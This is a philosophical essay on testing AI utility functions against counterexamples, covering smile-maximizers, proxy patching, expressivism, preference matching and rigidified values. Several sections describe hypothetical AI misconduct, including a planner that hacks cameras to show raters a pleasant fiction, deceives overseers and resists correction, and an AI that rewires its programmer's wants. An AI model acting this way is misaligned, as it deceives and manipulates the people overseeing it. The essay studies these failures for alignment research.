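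Yudkowsky's second objection grants Hibbard a perfect classifier of human smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A better understanding of happiness may not prevent this, because the machine could know that these people are miserable and still receive a high score for their smiles. The wired faces refute the smile count as a moral utility function, since it gives a horrible outcome a high score. They don't prove that every machine trained on smiles would produce this outcome, because Hibbard's example of his wife suggests that a mind trained on simple rewards can come to care about something else.

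### Why strange cases matter more for machines

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, reports that many people think a counterexample does less damage to a theory the more obscure or fantastic it is. If a moral theory gives an odd answer about molecular smiley faces, nobody will act on that answer, and the theory may still give good answers about lying and theft.

A machine that maximises a utility function is more likely to act on a wrongly high score, because it looks for the option that scores highest. Suppose a function scores most options correctly, between 0 and 100, but wrongly gives 1,000 to one harmful option in a million. Someone who considers ten options at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a harmful one. A machine that searches ten million options has a better than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one, and it will then choose a harmful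 option because nothing else scores as high.

*Fake Utility Functions* gives the example of a designer who wants a superintelligence to maximise complexity. When someone asks him about a mother's love for her children, he says the machine will encourage it because the relationship between parent and child is complex. Yudkowsky replies that a machine really trying to maximise complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex.

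Trainers also can't correct mistakes that a machine is still too weak to make. A young machine can't build molecular faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Yudkowsky argues that by the time it can build them, the vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh its trainers' frowns.

This argument applies only to options that the function overrates and the machine can bring about. The function underrates visits to the patient with the damaged nerve, so the robot would neglect him, but it would have no reason to seek out such patients. A case that would require changing the past may still show that the function is incorrect, but no machine can exploit it. Strange cases also matter less if the machine chooses from a short list of options that people have already checked.

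### Whether designers can patch a flawed function

Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless for a designer to add an exception for each failing case if the machine will face situations unlike its training, though he thinks the problem has deeper solutions. In *Fake Utility Functions* he claims that any attempt to replace human morality with something that merely serves it will need an infinite number of patches.

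Some flawed functions are easy to fix. Deleting 12s from the first statue function, −10h + 12s, ensures that it never depends on the statue. This works because the designer can see the whole formula and knows which term is wrong.

The smile count is harder to repair. If the designer counts only smiles on human faces, the machine can wire people's faces into smiles. If she forbids surgery, it can use drugs, and if she forbids drugs, it can threaten anyone who stops smiling. Each exception removes one high-scoring option, and the machine moves on to the next, which may be just as bad.

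In 2004 Hibbard made a more basic change, replacing the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning what human happiness is, guided by whether people agree with it. A second process learns how to behave, and its reward is human happiness as the recognizer currently defines it. This is an improvement because people can correct the definition after the machine is built. Yudkowsky argues that the old problem would return at the agreement step, with the machine producing tiny speakers that chirp their agreement instead of tiny smiling faces.

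Hibbard then listed six conditions for a fair test of his approach. One of them gives dead people the lowest possible level of happiness, which removes the machine's motive to kill unhappy people. But it also means that nobody can ever be better off dead, so the machine would never prefer to let a terminally ill patient in agony die, even if he begged it to. Another condition combines people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that the machine gains nothing merely by increasing the population. The first condition requires the machine to recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky answered that it should instead classify them the way people do, and he dismissed the other five conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

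Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if it covers every flaw, as the statue shows. Even for the smile count, a designer with a finite number of options to check would eventually find every error, though perhaps not soon enough to be useful. The claim is much more plausible for proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer cares about. Adding exceptions leaves the proxy in place, so the machine still gains from any way of producing smiles without happiness that nobody has listed. The designer could reward happiness directly, but then she would have to specify what happiness is, which she chose smiles to avoid. Yudkowsky supports his claim with imagined designs, not experiments, so it is unclear how many patches a real system would need and whether people could add them quickly enough.

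### Facts that matter only in some pairs

Matched pairs are less reliable for showing that a fact never matters. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns his cousin. Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

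Some critics deny that the two men are a good match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Scott Hill's objection that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith had no option of merely letting him die. Frances Kamm doubts that they are morally equal. She thinks that if it would bring the child back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to Rachels's inference. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, killing may be worse than letting die in other cases. Rachels's conclusion follows only if a relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases in which it varies. This would be true if the factors added up, but Kagan asks why they should not, for example, multiply.

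In the surgeon function −10h + 20hs, for example, need and consent (s) don't affect the score when the surgeon cuts nobody open (h = 0). Someone who tested s only in such cases would conclude that it never matters.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Let v(X) be the value of X being true. On the simplest version of additivity, v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y), so happiness must add the same value whether the person is virtuous or vicious, which rules out the Kantian view. But this version of additivity is absurd, because it implies that nothing has any value. If we put X in place of Y, we get v(X and X) = 2v(X). Since "X and X" means the same as X, v(X) = 2v(X), which is true only if v(X) = 0.

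Adding v(X) and v(Y) counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule is v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y), where the last term covers what "X and Y" adds to X. This rule is compatible with the Kantian view, so even someone who thinks value is additive can't assume that a fact that makes no difference in one pair makes none in another. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz also defends a form of additivity, on which a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. On such a view, one could treat happiness in a virtuous person as a single feature.

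The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a holist about reasons, gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy of a consideration that supports a belief in one case and counts against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

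Dancy also distinguishes claims about an act overall from claims about what one feature contributes. "Every extra smile makes an outcome better" is a claim about a contribution, and a torturer's smile is enough to refute it. A utility function ranks whole options, so a critic must refute it with an option that it ranks wrongly overall. A strange weight on one term doesn't refute the function if the other terms always compensate for it.

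The smile count fails despite these objections. Wiring people's faces is wrong even if smiles matter in other cases, and one wrong ranking is enough to refute the function. The objections do apply to a designer who deletes a fact from the function because it makes no difference in one pair of cases. A designer who tested consent on the surgeon's day off would delete the term 20hs, leaving −10h, which penalises every operation.

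A utility function can pass many tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose it takes 20 yes-or-no facts as inputs. For any one fact, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, pairs of cases that differ only in that fact. If the fact is irrelevant but changes the ranking in one of these pairs, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 0.2 percent chance of including that pair.

Random tests still provide useful evidence about ordinary cases. A function that passes 3,000 random pairs probably fails on fewer than one in a thousand such pairs. But a strong optimiser doesn't choose cases at random, so a low failure rate gives limited reassurance.

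### When to trust the theory instead

The last step of the test assumes that considered judgement is right and the function is wrong. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2015) argues that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false. The crucial assumption is that intuitive judgements about imagined cases are a good way to find the truth.

Weatherson gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Slavery seemed morally acceptable to many people for thousands of years. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. She has a justified true belief about the time, but she doesn't seem to know it. Most philosophers think such cases refute the theory, but Weatherson suggests it might be true anyway. He notes that philosophers are already more cautious in ethics. Utilitarians,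 for example, admit that punishing an innocent person seems wrong, but say that in rare cases it may not be wrong.

Weatherson thinks a good theory should be simple, use theoretically important concepts, and have few counterexamples and not too many unacceptable theoretical consequences. A theory that does well in other respects can survive some counterexamples, especially if its defenders can explain why people have the mistaken intuitions. Ichikawa argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that such explanations are harder to give than philosophers sometimes realise, although he also thinks philosophers have exaggerated their importance.

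These criteria give little support to the smile count. It is simple, but it conflicts with too many of our judgements about how to treat people. Weatherson allows a theory to reform our judgements, but not to overturn nearly all of them. The statue functions aren't even simple, because each adds a clause about a statue to a rule about harm.

Weatherson's argument also partly supports the charge of irrelevance. He thinks normative theories should avoid arbitrariness as much as possible, and that people usually consider this more important than matching intuitions about cases. He would reject a theory of good decisions that made the best choice depend on which outcome we treat as neutral, because we could then change the right answer by redescribing the same choice. He also cites Peter Unger's argument that our judgements about cases depend on how conspicuous the suffering is, which isn't morally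 relevant. In those cases the irrelevant fact affects our judgement, so a critic who tests a function against that judgement may reject a good function.

Designers also need more confidence in a theory than philosophers do. A philosopher who is 90 percent sure of a theory despite a counterexample can reasonably go on believing it. But if a designer who is equally sure builds the theory into a powerful machine, she accepts a one in ten chance that the machine will do something terrible when the case in the counterexample arises. She could reasonably believe the theory and still refuse to build it in.

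### Proposing and breaking

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) uses counterexamples to design training methods for AI. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story has to explain how training would lead to this behaviour, so it needs more detail than a case that only shows a utility function scoring a bad outcome highly.

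In Christiano's first example, people watch videos of predicted futures and rate them, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. He imagines an AI that understands the world better than the raters do. It gains influence in ways they can't see, then hacks the cameras to show them a pleasant fiction. High ratings indicate good outcomes only as long as the videos show what actually happens, much as the smile count measures happiness only as long as people who smile are happy.

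Christiano next considers giving people AI assistants to point out consequences they would miss. This could fail if the AI's model of the world is too complex to divide into pieces that the assistants can check. He then considers training the AI to find models of the world that people can understand, and imagines this failing because the AI simulates the world atom by atom. That story turned out to be inconsistent, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he thinks a revised version, in which the AI uses a less detailed model that is still alien to people, could happen.

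A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, presents this method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an AI that guards a diamond to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the cameras. The breaker looks for a case in which the proposal fails. The basic difficulty is that whenever people know the truth, an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what people would believe, so training on those answers can't distinguish between the two.

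Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He likes the approach partly because thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how a method behaves in practice. He thinks researchers will at best have convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, but no proof of safety, and experiments could still reveal failures nobody imagined.

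Much of the early discussion concerned what makes a story plausible. The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough to justify abandoning a proposal. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. This standard may lead him to reject methods that would have worked in practice, but it is reasonable if he wants a method that works in the worst case.

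Christiano described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange kind of failure. Yudkowsky objected that it is what normally happens when a machine optimises for almost anything. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but that engineers don't choose designs at random. Yudkowsky replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, while nobody yet knows how to design an AI that avoids this failure. They disagree about how likely failure is, which a counterexample can't settle because it shows only that a design can fail.

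The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since worked on ways to learn about a neural network without testing it case by case. Its researchers want to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as they could by running it on random inputs. For one simple kind of network, their algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than random sampling does. However, a network with a good average output can still produce a rare disastrous one, which a strong optimiser might find.

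## Making wrongness depend on what people want

Counting smiles fails because people can smile without being happy. A designer might give up on such proxies and build an AI that does what people want. What people want could also have been different, but it seems far more relevant to what is wrong than the direction a statue faces. Waiters, doctors and friends ask people what they want before deciding what to do for them.

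### The "do what I want" function

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky supposes that a programmer gives an AI the principle "Do what I want", and that its utility function ends up with these values:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly wants X | 20 of X | +20 |
| Strongly wants Y | 20 of X | 0 |
| Weakly wants X | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Strongly wants Y | 30 of Y | +60 |

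The numbers fit a simple rule that scores each unit of what the programmer wants as 1 if she wants it weakly and 2 if she wants it strongly, and scores units of anything else as 0. The rule gives sensible results as long as her wants stay the same. An AI that can make either 20 of X or 30 of Y will make X if she weakly wants X (20 against 0) and Y if she strongly wants Y (60 against 0).

But the AI can also change what she wants. Suppose she weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. The AI could make 20 of X and score 20, or it could alter her brain so that she strongly wants Y, make 30 of Y and score 60. The AI also chooses Y, so it will pick something durable and easy to obtain. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms. A tonne of iron contains about 10²⁸ atoms, which at two points each would score about 2 × 10²⁸. He concludes that an AI with this function would destroy the world.

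The function makes the value of iron depend on the state of the programmer's brain, and the AI gains by changing that state. Similarly, −10h + 20hs makes the value of harm depend on which way the statue faces.

Yudkowsky thinks patches would fail here too. The programmer could make the AI ignore how strongly she wants things, so that it scores 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise. But suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of obtaining X and a 99 percent chance of rewiring her to want iron, which it can certainly supply. Rewiring her then has an expected score of 0.99, against 0.9 for trying to get X. She could forbid the AI to change her at all, but then it couldn't talk to her, because conversation changes people. If she forbids only certain kinds of change, the AI has a reason to look for others.

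One commenter replied that the AI could count only the wants people had before it started running. This would remove the motive for rewiring, but the AI would have to keep using whatever people wanted on that date.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't judge futures this way. If they did, they would be delighted to have an AI make them want something easy to provide. Most people would be horrified, although another commenter wrote that they wouldn't mind being "blissed out by iron atoms".

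### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explains the mistake by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first answers the question of what 2 + 3 is, and the second answers the question of what it will itself output. The first is wrong if it displays 6, but the second is right whether it displays 5, 6 or 900.

He thinks people are like the first calculator. Someone deciding what to do asks how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and many other things. They aren't asking what they will decide, because if they were, any decision would be right.

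Nobody can write this question out in full, which is a problem for a designer. Yudkowsky imagines the first calculator trying to build an AI to answer its question, although the calculator can't read its own circuits. It might tell the AI to answer whatever question it finds in those circuits. But if the AI scores 1 whenever it answers the question the calculator is asking, it can rewire the calculator to ask something easier, such as what 0 + 0 is.

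Unlike the second calculator, an AI that tries to do what its programmer wants can be wrong, because it can easily misunderstand her. But it can also be right without finding anything out, as the calculator can, by changing what she wants to match what it has already done.

Yudkowsky was partly answering the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it defines "should" by what a person would do. He held that "I should do X" means that X answers the person's underlying question, whatever they end up doing. Ord still wanted to know what determines which question a person is asking.

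### If people approved of kicking dogs

Philosophers have a similar dispute about response-dependent theories of morality. On these theories, what makes an act right is that it would cause a certain response, such as approval or desire, in people under ideal conditions. Ideal conditions might include knowing all the facts and vividly imagining the consequences. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, asks what these theories imply about people whose feelings differ from ours. We can set out the argument in steps:

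1. Suppose that what makes an act right is that people would approve of it under ideal conditions.
2. People could have had a psychology that made them approve of kicking dogs, even under ideal conditions.
3. So if people had been like that, kicking dogs would have been right.
4. But kicking dogs would still have been wrong.
5. So approval under ideal conditions is not what makes acts right.

The fourth step requires that the dogs feel the same pain in both cases, so that only people's approval differs. If the dogs in the second case felt nothing, kicking them might be harmless, but then the circumstances would have changed too. The philosopher David Lewis, who himself defended a theory of this kind, raised the same worry about people who would value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above everything else.

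Some defenders accept that feelings vary but expect people to agree under ideal conditions. Koons calls this expectation the myth of the innocent disposition. A person's dispositions already reflect their upbringing and moral beliefs, so someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals after learning all the facts, while someone else might not object to killing them painlessly. A defender can't require people in ideal conditions to have the correct moral beliefs, because the theory is meant to explain which beliefs are correct. Koons thinks removing all their moral beliefs wouldn't help, because the remaining responses would be too crude to settle much.

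This makes agreement doubtful, though it doesn't prove that informed people would disagree. Even if everyone alive would agree, people with a different psychology might have agreed on something else. Others resist the third step by rigidification, which ties "right" to the responses people actually have.

Koons thinks response-dependent theories get the explanation backwards. People's approval may be evidence that an act is right, because people are often sensitive to what matters, but it doesn't make the act right. Feelings can also be irrational, and an irrational feeling doesn't justify acting on it. Koons accepts that morality might never have arisen among creatures with no concern for each other. Concern for others may explain why people have moral rules at all without determining which acts are wrong.

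He argues separately against theories that define wrongness by a single emotion. After Chinese soldiers had killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk said he felt sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people might feel anger or bitterness, and none of them would be making a mistake. People also get angry about mere incompetence, so anger doesn't reliably pick out wrong acts. This argument is weaker against theories based on general disapproval, which can include all these emotions.

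Some theories say that an act is wrong if it *merits* anger, and Koons doesn't direct his main argument at these. On such a theory, slavery always merited outrage, even when most people were incapable of feeling it. The theory avoids the problem with kicking dogs, but it doesn't help a programmer much, because she would have to know which acts merit anger before she could write the function.

### Whether "wrong because we disapprove" is a moral claim

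Expressivists seem especially vulnerable to the kicked-dog argument. They think moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe moral facts. If there are no moral facts for our attitudes to match, it may seem that kicking dogs can be wrong only because people disapprove of it.

The leading expressivist Simon Blackburn replies that "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" is itself a moral claim, and a repugnant one. Someone who accepts it should stop objecting to kicking dogs as soon as people stop disapproving. Blackburn disapproves of such fickle standards. He condemns kicking dogs because it hurts them, and it would hurt them just as much even if everyone approved.

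Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, defends this reply by pointing out that expressivism is a theory of moral judgement and not of moral value. It implies that we would make different judgements if our attitudes changed, but not that the new judgements would be as good as the old ones. If Sinclair became enthusiastic about torture, he might call it right, but he would be misguided because torture would still cause the same pain.

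Nick Zangwill objects that Blackburn treats a truth about moral concepts as merely a moral opinion. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" knows that people can misapply it, which would be impossible if thinking an act wrong made it wrong. A person who denies this seems to misunderstand the word, even if they behave well.

Sinclair agrees that this is a conceptual truth, and explains it by the purpose of moral language, which he thinks is to coordinate people's attitudes and actions so that they can live together. He imagines Freddy, who calls acts "blad" when he disapproves of them and thinks he applies the word correctly whenever he applies it. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can only say that he thinks it is or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Faye also expresses disapproval with a word, "bland", but she thinks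 its correct use depends on something other than her using it. She can say that kicking dogs is bland because it hurts them, which might persuade someone. Freddy's word can't coordinate people's attitudes and actions the way moral words do, because he can't give them reasons to share his disapproval.

Freddy is much like the second calculator, since whatever he says is correct by his own standard. But Sinclair's argument rules out only views on which our own moral judgements make acts right or wrong. His example is someone who thinks acts are wrong if they make Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, blush. People could be mistaken about what makes Brown blush and so misapply "wrong", and they could still use the word to coordinate. Sinclair objects to this view only because it is implausible as a moral position.

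A function that makes wrongness depend on what a programmer wants also doesn't misuse the word "wrong", because people could be mistaken about what she wants and could coordinate their behavior around it. A critic has to give moral reasons against the function, such as the harm that would follow if she wanted something cruel.

C. S. Jenkins raises another problem for expressivists by distinguishing what it takes for something to be funny from what it is to be funny. Perhaps what it takes for the comic character Blackadder to be funny is for him to sing a song about a goblin, but what it is for him to be funny is for him to make us laugh. Jenkins thinks expressivists may have to treat wrongness the same way, so that pain is what it takes for an act to be wrong, but its wrongness consists in our disapproval.

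Sinclair replies that "funny" just means producing mirth, while expressivists offer no such definition of "wrong". If they must say what it is for an act to be wrong, they can say that the standards of the practice people use to coordinate warrant disapproval of it. This makes wrongness independent of any one person's feelings, but a society could presumably coordinate well around kicking dogs. To explain why kicking them would still be wrong there, Sinclair has to rely on Blackburn's moral objection.

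### Covariation and explanation

Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, finds a mistake in the first step of Blackburn's reply. Blackburn takes "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean the same as "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". He then works out what attitudes people express by asserting and by denying this conditional, and sides with the denial on moral grounds. But the conditional means only that wrongness and disapproval vary together, not that disapproval explains wrongness, as "because" implies.

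Berker illustrates the difference with utilitarianism. Suppose that people are always required to do whatever maximizes happiness, and that some act A does so. Then all of these are true:

- If A didn't maximize happiness, it wouldn't be required.
- If A weren't required, it wouldn't maximize happiness.
- A is required because it maximizes happiness.

A is required if and only if it maximizes happiness, but the fact that it maximizes happiness explains why it is required, and not the reverse.

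He offers expressivists a better account of "because". When someone says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain, they express disapproval of kicking dogs based on their belief that it causes pain. Expressivists can then reject "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" by objecting to anyone who bases their disapproval on the fact that they disapprove. This account keeps Blackburn's moral reply without treating covariation as explanation.

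Most people would say that they disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong, and the repair doesn't explain what they mean. On the standard expressivist account, a speaker who says "I believe that kicking dogs is wrong" is reporting their own disapproval. Saying that they disapprove because it is wrong therefore seems to mean that they disapprove because they disapprove, which isn't what anybody means by it. Some expressivists reply that people should give the dog's pain as their reason instead of the wrongness. Berker answers that even if nobody should use the sentence, expressivists still have to explain what it means.

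The difference between covariation and explanation also affects how designers can test a utility function. Suppose one function subtracts 10 for each act that hurts a dog, and another subtracts 10 for each act towards a dog that people disapprove of:

| Act | Pain function | Disapproval function |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog where people disapprove | −10 | −10 |
| Stroking a dog where nobody minds | 0 | 0 |
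| Kicking a dog where people approve | −10 | 0 |
| Kicking a toy dog where people disapprove | 0 | −10 |

In a town where people disapprove of exactly those acts that hurt dogs, the two functions always give the same scores, so someone who tested them only there would find no difference. The disapproval function scores acts correctly in that town, but for the wrong reason. If some children in the town keep kicking a dog, an AI with the pain function has to stop the kicking to raise its score. An AI with the disapproval function could also persuade the town that kicking dogs is fine, and will if that is easier.

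A matched pair of cases can distinguish a function based on disapproval from one based on pain, because approval can change while the pain stays the same. This test doesn't work for facts that go together in every possible case. If utilitarianism is true, being required and maximizing happiness are two such facts. A machine would make the same choices whichever of the two its function used, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to know why acts are right. Confusing disapproval with pain is more dangerous, because an AI can reduce people's disapproval of an act without reducing the pain it causes.

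A fact can also explain why an act is wrong even if the act would have been wrong without it. Suppose someone kicks a dog after promising its owner not to. The dog's pain and the broken promise are each enough to make the kick wrong, so it would still be wrong if either were absent. Berker mentions such cases as another reason to distinguish explanation from covariation. A designer who changed one of these facts at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

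### Preferences as evidence

"Do what I want" is close to a principle behind much current AI research. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it preference matching. On this view, an AI is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. They accept this for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. But they think it fails as a general aim, because people form their preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as they learn, reflect or get used to their situation.

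This last kind of change causes trouble even when no AI is involved. Someone who has lived for years under oppressive conditions may come to prefer only what those conditions allow, and their new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. An AI that satisfies the new preferences might help keep the person in those conditions. An AI that optimizes for current preferences may also manipulate them, and it isn't obvious how to specify which influences are legitimate.

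Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that researchers often misdescribe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, as alignment with human preferences. In this method, raters compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters usually answer a narrower question than which response they prefer, such as which of two responses follows the instructions better, and they may have no use for either response themselves. Their answers are therefore evidence about a standard, much as Koons thinks approval can be evidence that an act is right.

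*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the evidence soon goes out of date. Developers collect the ratings at one time, and the finished model keeps optimizing for those ratings while its users and the world change.

Whether a developer treats ratings as the target or only as evidence affects what counts as an error, even though the reward model fits the same answers either way. Suppose most raters see nothing harmful in sexually demeaning images. If the aim is to match their preferences, a model that produces such images has succeeded. If their ratings are evidence about harm, the developer has reason to think the raters missed something, and might give more weight to the people the images demean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving priority to those people, partly because they often know more about the harm.

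As an alternative, they propose that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected would negotiate and agree on. It would respect a person's values as well as their immediate requests, leave hard choices to them, and refuse to harm others. Critics could object that this makes the standards depend on another contingent fact, what people agree on, and that a society of dog-kickers might agree on cruel standards.

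Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing a procedure for making decisions from a standard of rightness. Agreement can be a fair way to decide how an AI should behave even if it doesn't make that behaviour right, just as a jury's verdict doesn't make someone guilty. But this leaves open what the right standard is, and how anyone would know that an agreement had failed to meet it.

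### Wants that settle what is good for someone

Some wants seem to settle what is good for a person. If Ann loves pistachio ice cream and Ben can't stand it, neither is mistaken, and an AI buying dessert should get it for Ann and something else for Ben. The right choice changes even if the two cases differ only in what the person likes.

Koons accepts such cases. He points out that a thick-skinned person may enjoy a joke at their expense that would be cruel to someone more sensitive, but the same rule against cruelty applies to both. Manners vary between societies, as driving conventions do, so returning a gift might be polite in one and insulting in another. Ann's tastes, the sensitive person's feelings and local customs are all circumstances to which we apply a constant standard.

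A defender of "do what I want" can say the same about every want, since "give people whatever they want" is also a constant standard. In terms of Estlund's distinction, the objection must then be that the function operates on wants in the wrong way. It goes wrong by giving equal credit for serving Ann what she likes and for changing her tastes until she likes what is in the freezer, not by giving her pistachio.

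Changing someone's tastes isn't always bad. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether people would refuse a pill that swapped the tastes of vegetable juice and milkshakes. The commenter also mentioned people who study ascetic philosophies to live more simply, and so seem to make their own desires easier to satisfy. Another commenter replied that such people change only the desires that serve as a means to something else, and keep their deeper values.

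This reply works well for the pill. Someone who takes it probably wants to be healthy and to enjoy their food, and the pill helps with both. The programmer had no such reason to want iron. But the four utilities in Yudkowsky's table depend only on what she wants and what exists, so the AI scores the same whether she would have welcomed the change or fought it.

A person's wants are an even weaker guide to what is wrong when they concern someone else. A man who enjoys kicking his dog may be the best judge of whether he enjoys it. A preference-matching AI would therefore have a reason to help him kick the dog, even though his enjoyment does nothing to reduce the dog's pain.

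## Fixing the standard to people's actual values

The kicked-dog argument relies on the premise that if approval makes acts right, people with different feelings would have made different acts right. A defender can reject this premise through rigidification, which makes "right" refer to whatever our actual values favour, even in imagined worlds. When we imagine people who approve of kicking dogs, we still judge the kicks by our own values, so the kicks are still wrong.

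### The murder pill

Arbital illustrates the idea with a pill that makes people think it is right to secretly murder 12-year-olds. People deciding whether to take the pill should not favor it on the grounds that the murders will be all right afterwards, because the pill changes only their beliefs about what is right.

The proposal takes a person's actual values to be their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want after learning more, weighing more arguments and understanding themselves better. It doesn't use what they want at the moment, because people often want things by mistake. If a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it if they knew what was there. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone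 who campaigns against green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the campaign comes from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

Let E(v) be the utility function we get by extrapolating values v. On the unfixed reading, we score an outcome in an imagined world with E(v′), where v′ are the values people have in that world. On the fixed reading, we always use E(v), where v are the values people actually have. Suppose the pill works so deeply that no amount of reflection would undo it:

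| World | Act | Unfixed reading | Fixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Stabbing a child | Wrong | Wrong |
| Imagined world where everyone has taken the pill | Stabbing a child | Right | Wrong |
| Imagined world with our values, where the knife is a stage prop | "Stabbing" a child in a play | Fine | Fine |

The last row shows that the fixed reading still responds to circumstances. It ignores only changes in the values of the people we imagine.

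The difference also affects whether someone should take the pill. Suppose a murder scores −10 by their present values and +10 by the values the pill would give them. On the unfixed reading, taking the pill and committing one murder scores 10, while refusing it scores 0. On the fixed reading, the murder scores −10, so they should refuse.

Fixing the programmer's wants has the same effect on the "do what I want" function, because rewiring her no longer raises the score. One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* described this as taking the derivative with respect to what exists while holding the programmer's desire constant.

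### Counting apples

Arbital treats rightness as the output of a function similar to counting, but much more complicated. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add an apple. If history had gone differently, people might have performed some other operation when they looked at the table, but they wouldn't have been counting apples, and there would still have been six. Similarly, changing someone's brain can change which function it computes, but not what any function outputs for the same inputs.

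A person's brain can still be good evidence about the answer. Suppose a superintelligence told you how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach if you knew everything it knew and could think very quickly. You would learn how many grains there are, even though your brain doesn't affect the number. Likewise, on Arbital's account, if a trustworthy AI told you that you wouldn't want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, you would learn something about whether eating cows is right.

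G. E. Moore's open question argument is a common objection to definitions of this kind. Someone can sensibly ask whether what they would want after reflection is really good, which would be silly if the two were the same thing. Arbital replies that two things can be the same without this being obvious, and that a person might need to think for a long time to see that they are.

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky supports the comparison with an argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Many people think God could not make slaughtering babies good by commanding it. Yudkowsky adds that rewriting a stone tablet of morality couldn't make it good either, nor could changing any other physical thing. He concludes that rightness is a matter of logic, not physics.

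Fixing the standard to people's actual values helps explain why the pill doesn't change what is right, but no physical change can alter any mathematical function. The statue function −10h + 20hs has the same output for the same inputs whatever anyone does to their brain, and it still gives harming people a positive score when the statue faces east. Fixing a standard therefore stops it from changing with people's wants, but doesn't remove irrelevant facts that it already uses.

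### Sweet brownies and oval eggs

Philosophers often explain this kind of fixing with Saul Kripke's account of names. We can tell someone who Aristotle was by calling him Alexander's teacher. But if someone else had taught Alexander, Aristotle would still have been Aristotle. The description helps us pick out the man, and the name still refers to him when we imagine situations in which the description is false. Kripke calls such a name a rigid designator. Similarly, we might use our values to pick out a standard that "right" still refers to when we imagine having other values.

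Several philosophers have suggested that this is Yudkowsky's view, but he declines the label. He says that someone who hears the sound "num-berz" and thinks of geometry has connected the sound to something else, not made a false claim. He cares about fairness rather than the word "fair", and for three people who find a pie at the same moment, fairness means a third each. He also thinks everything is either physics or logic, and he isn't interested in designation unless someone can explain it in those terms.

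Yudkowsky is right that a rule about a word gives nobody a reason to refuse the murder pill. Someone could invent a well-defined word, "zight", for whatever people want after taking any pills they like. People refuse the pill because they care about children. But Yudkowsky still needs to fix the standard in the way the label describes, because he too judges imagined murders by the standard we have now.

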